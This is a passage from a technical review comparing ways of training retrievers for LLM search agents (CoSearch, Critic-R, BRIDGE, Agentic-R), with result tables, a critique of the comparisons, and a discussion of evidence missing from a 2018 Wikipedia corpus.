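Joint training had a clearer effect on the number of searches, which averaged 1.67 per question with CoSearch and 2.62 with the frozen ranker. The agent probably makes up for poorer rankings by searching more, which would hide part of the difference in answer quality. Fewer searches also save a lot of computation, because the ranker reads 50 passages for each search.

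An agent can also compensate by reading more passages. An agent without a ranker scored 0.555 when it read ten passages per search, slightly higher than the frozen-ranker system scored with its usual five.

### Critic-R: learning from an agent that stays frozen

*Critic-R* (Alam, Salemi and Zamani, 2026) trains a retriever without changing the agent. After each search, a separate critic model reads what the agent writes about the passages. If the passages did not provide what the agent needed, the critic rewrites the query and the system searches again. Passages that met the need become positive training examples and rejected ones become negative examples, but only if the final answer was right. Credit therefore goes to the step where the agent used the passage.

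The team started from Stella-400M, a ready-made retriever, and tested the trained retriever with a 14-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent. The table shows average exact match over four sets of multi-step questions, without rewriting by the critic.

| Passages per search | Untuned Stella | Agentic-R's retriever | Critic-R's retriever | Critic-R's retriever, trained without the agent's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
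| 1 | 34.7 | 36.7 | 37.9 | 36.1 |
| 3 | 40.0 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 39.0 |
| 5 | 41.5 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 39.7 |

Feedback from a frozen agent added 1.2 to 3.2 points to an already strong retriever. But when the critic judged the passages without the agent's reasoning, the tuned retriever did worse than untuned Stella at three and five passages.

Alam and colleagues present their lead over Agentic-R's retriever as a win over co-training, but the two retrievers started from different models. Untuned Stella performed about as well as Agentic-R's retriever at three and five passages. Replacing an older retriever could therefore help about as much as tuning it in alternation with an agent.

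The critic can also rewrite queries when the system is in use. With untuned Stella and one passage per search, these rewrites raised the score from 34.7% to 39.0%, a larger gain than tuning the retriever gave. Reading three passages without a critic gave 40.0%.

Labels for agents' queries can also come from a teacher model instead of final answers. In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), the teacher selects passages by criteria written for each query.

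### BRIDGE: updating the retriever while the agent learns

BRIDGE (Xiao et al., September 2026) trains part of the retriever itself in the same run as the agent. It trains a small set of weights added to E5's query encoder and keeps the passage vectors fixed. The retriever's loss combines the original RAG objective, applied at each search, with a share of the reward for the whole attempt.

BRIDGE divides that reward among the candidate passages in proportion to their posteriors. The passages that best support the right answer therefore gain most when an attempt does better than the others at the same question, and lose most when it does worse, even if the agent's reasoning was at fault. The RAG objective should partly correct this, because it does not depend on whether the attempt succeeded.

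With a 3-billion-parameter agent, BRIDGE averaged 41.5% exact match over the seven question sets, compared with 34.4% for VT-Search, the best system with a frozen retriever. With a 7-billion-parameter agent, the lead was smaller, 48.2% against 45.9%. Xiao and colleagues also ran Agentic-R with the smaller agent, and it scored 31.9%, below VT-Search and Search-R1. Agentic-R's advantage over a frozen retriever may therefore depend on the agent's size.

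The BRIDGE paper also compares training schedules. Tuning the retriever before the agent worked better than the reverse order. Two simple versions that updated both models in the same run did not beat this retriever-first schedule, but BRIDGE did. Xiao and colleagues credit its design, in which the retriever keeps adapting to the current agent and the agent learns from what that retriever finds.

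BRIDGE's lead could simply come from its richer training signal, since it is the only version whose retriever learned from both the reward and the RAG objective. One of the two simple versions trained the retriever only on the reward, while the other simple version and the sequential version used only the RAG objective. Giving the sequential version both signals would test whether updating the models together adds anything.

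### Missing evidence in the shared collection

Agentic-R, CoSearch, Critic-R and BRIDGE all ran their main experiments on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues found that this collection lacks 295,331 of the supporting documents for three common sets of multi-step questions. Of their 9,000 training questions, 3,321 had missing evidence. A Search-R1 agent still answered 1,697 of those correctly at least once, presumably often from memory.

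Adding the missing documents before training raised the agents' scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between training methods. The advantage almost disappeared when Zhao and colleagues left the affected questions out of the training data, so rewarding guesses seems to have caused the lower scores.

Their experiments kept the retriever frozen. The harm could be greater when the retriever or ranker also learns from the final answer, because whatever passages the agent had read are then rewarded when it guesses correctly by luck. Agentic-R's relevance threshold should exclude many such cases, but CoSearch's reward doesn't exclude them when none of the 50 passages contains the answer. Agentic-R's 3.3-point gain over E5 is within the range that Zhao and colleagues got from repairing the collection, so it could change noticeably on the corrected version.
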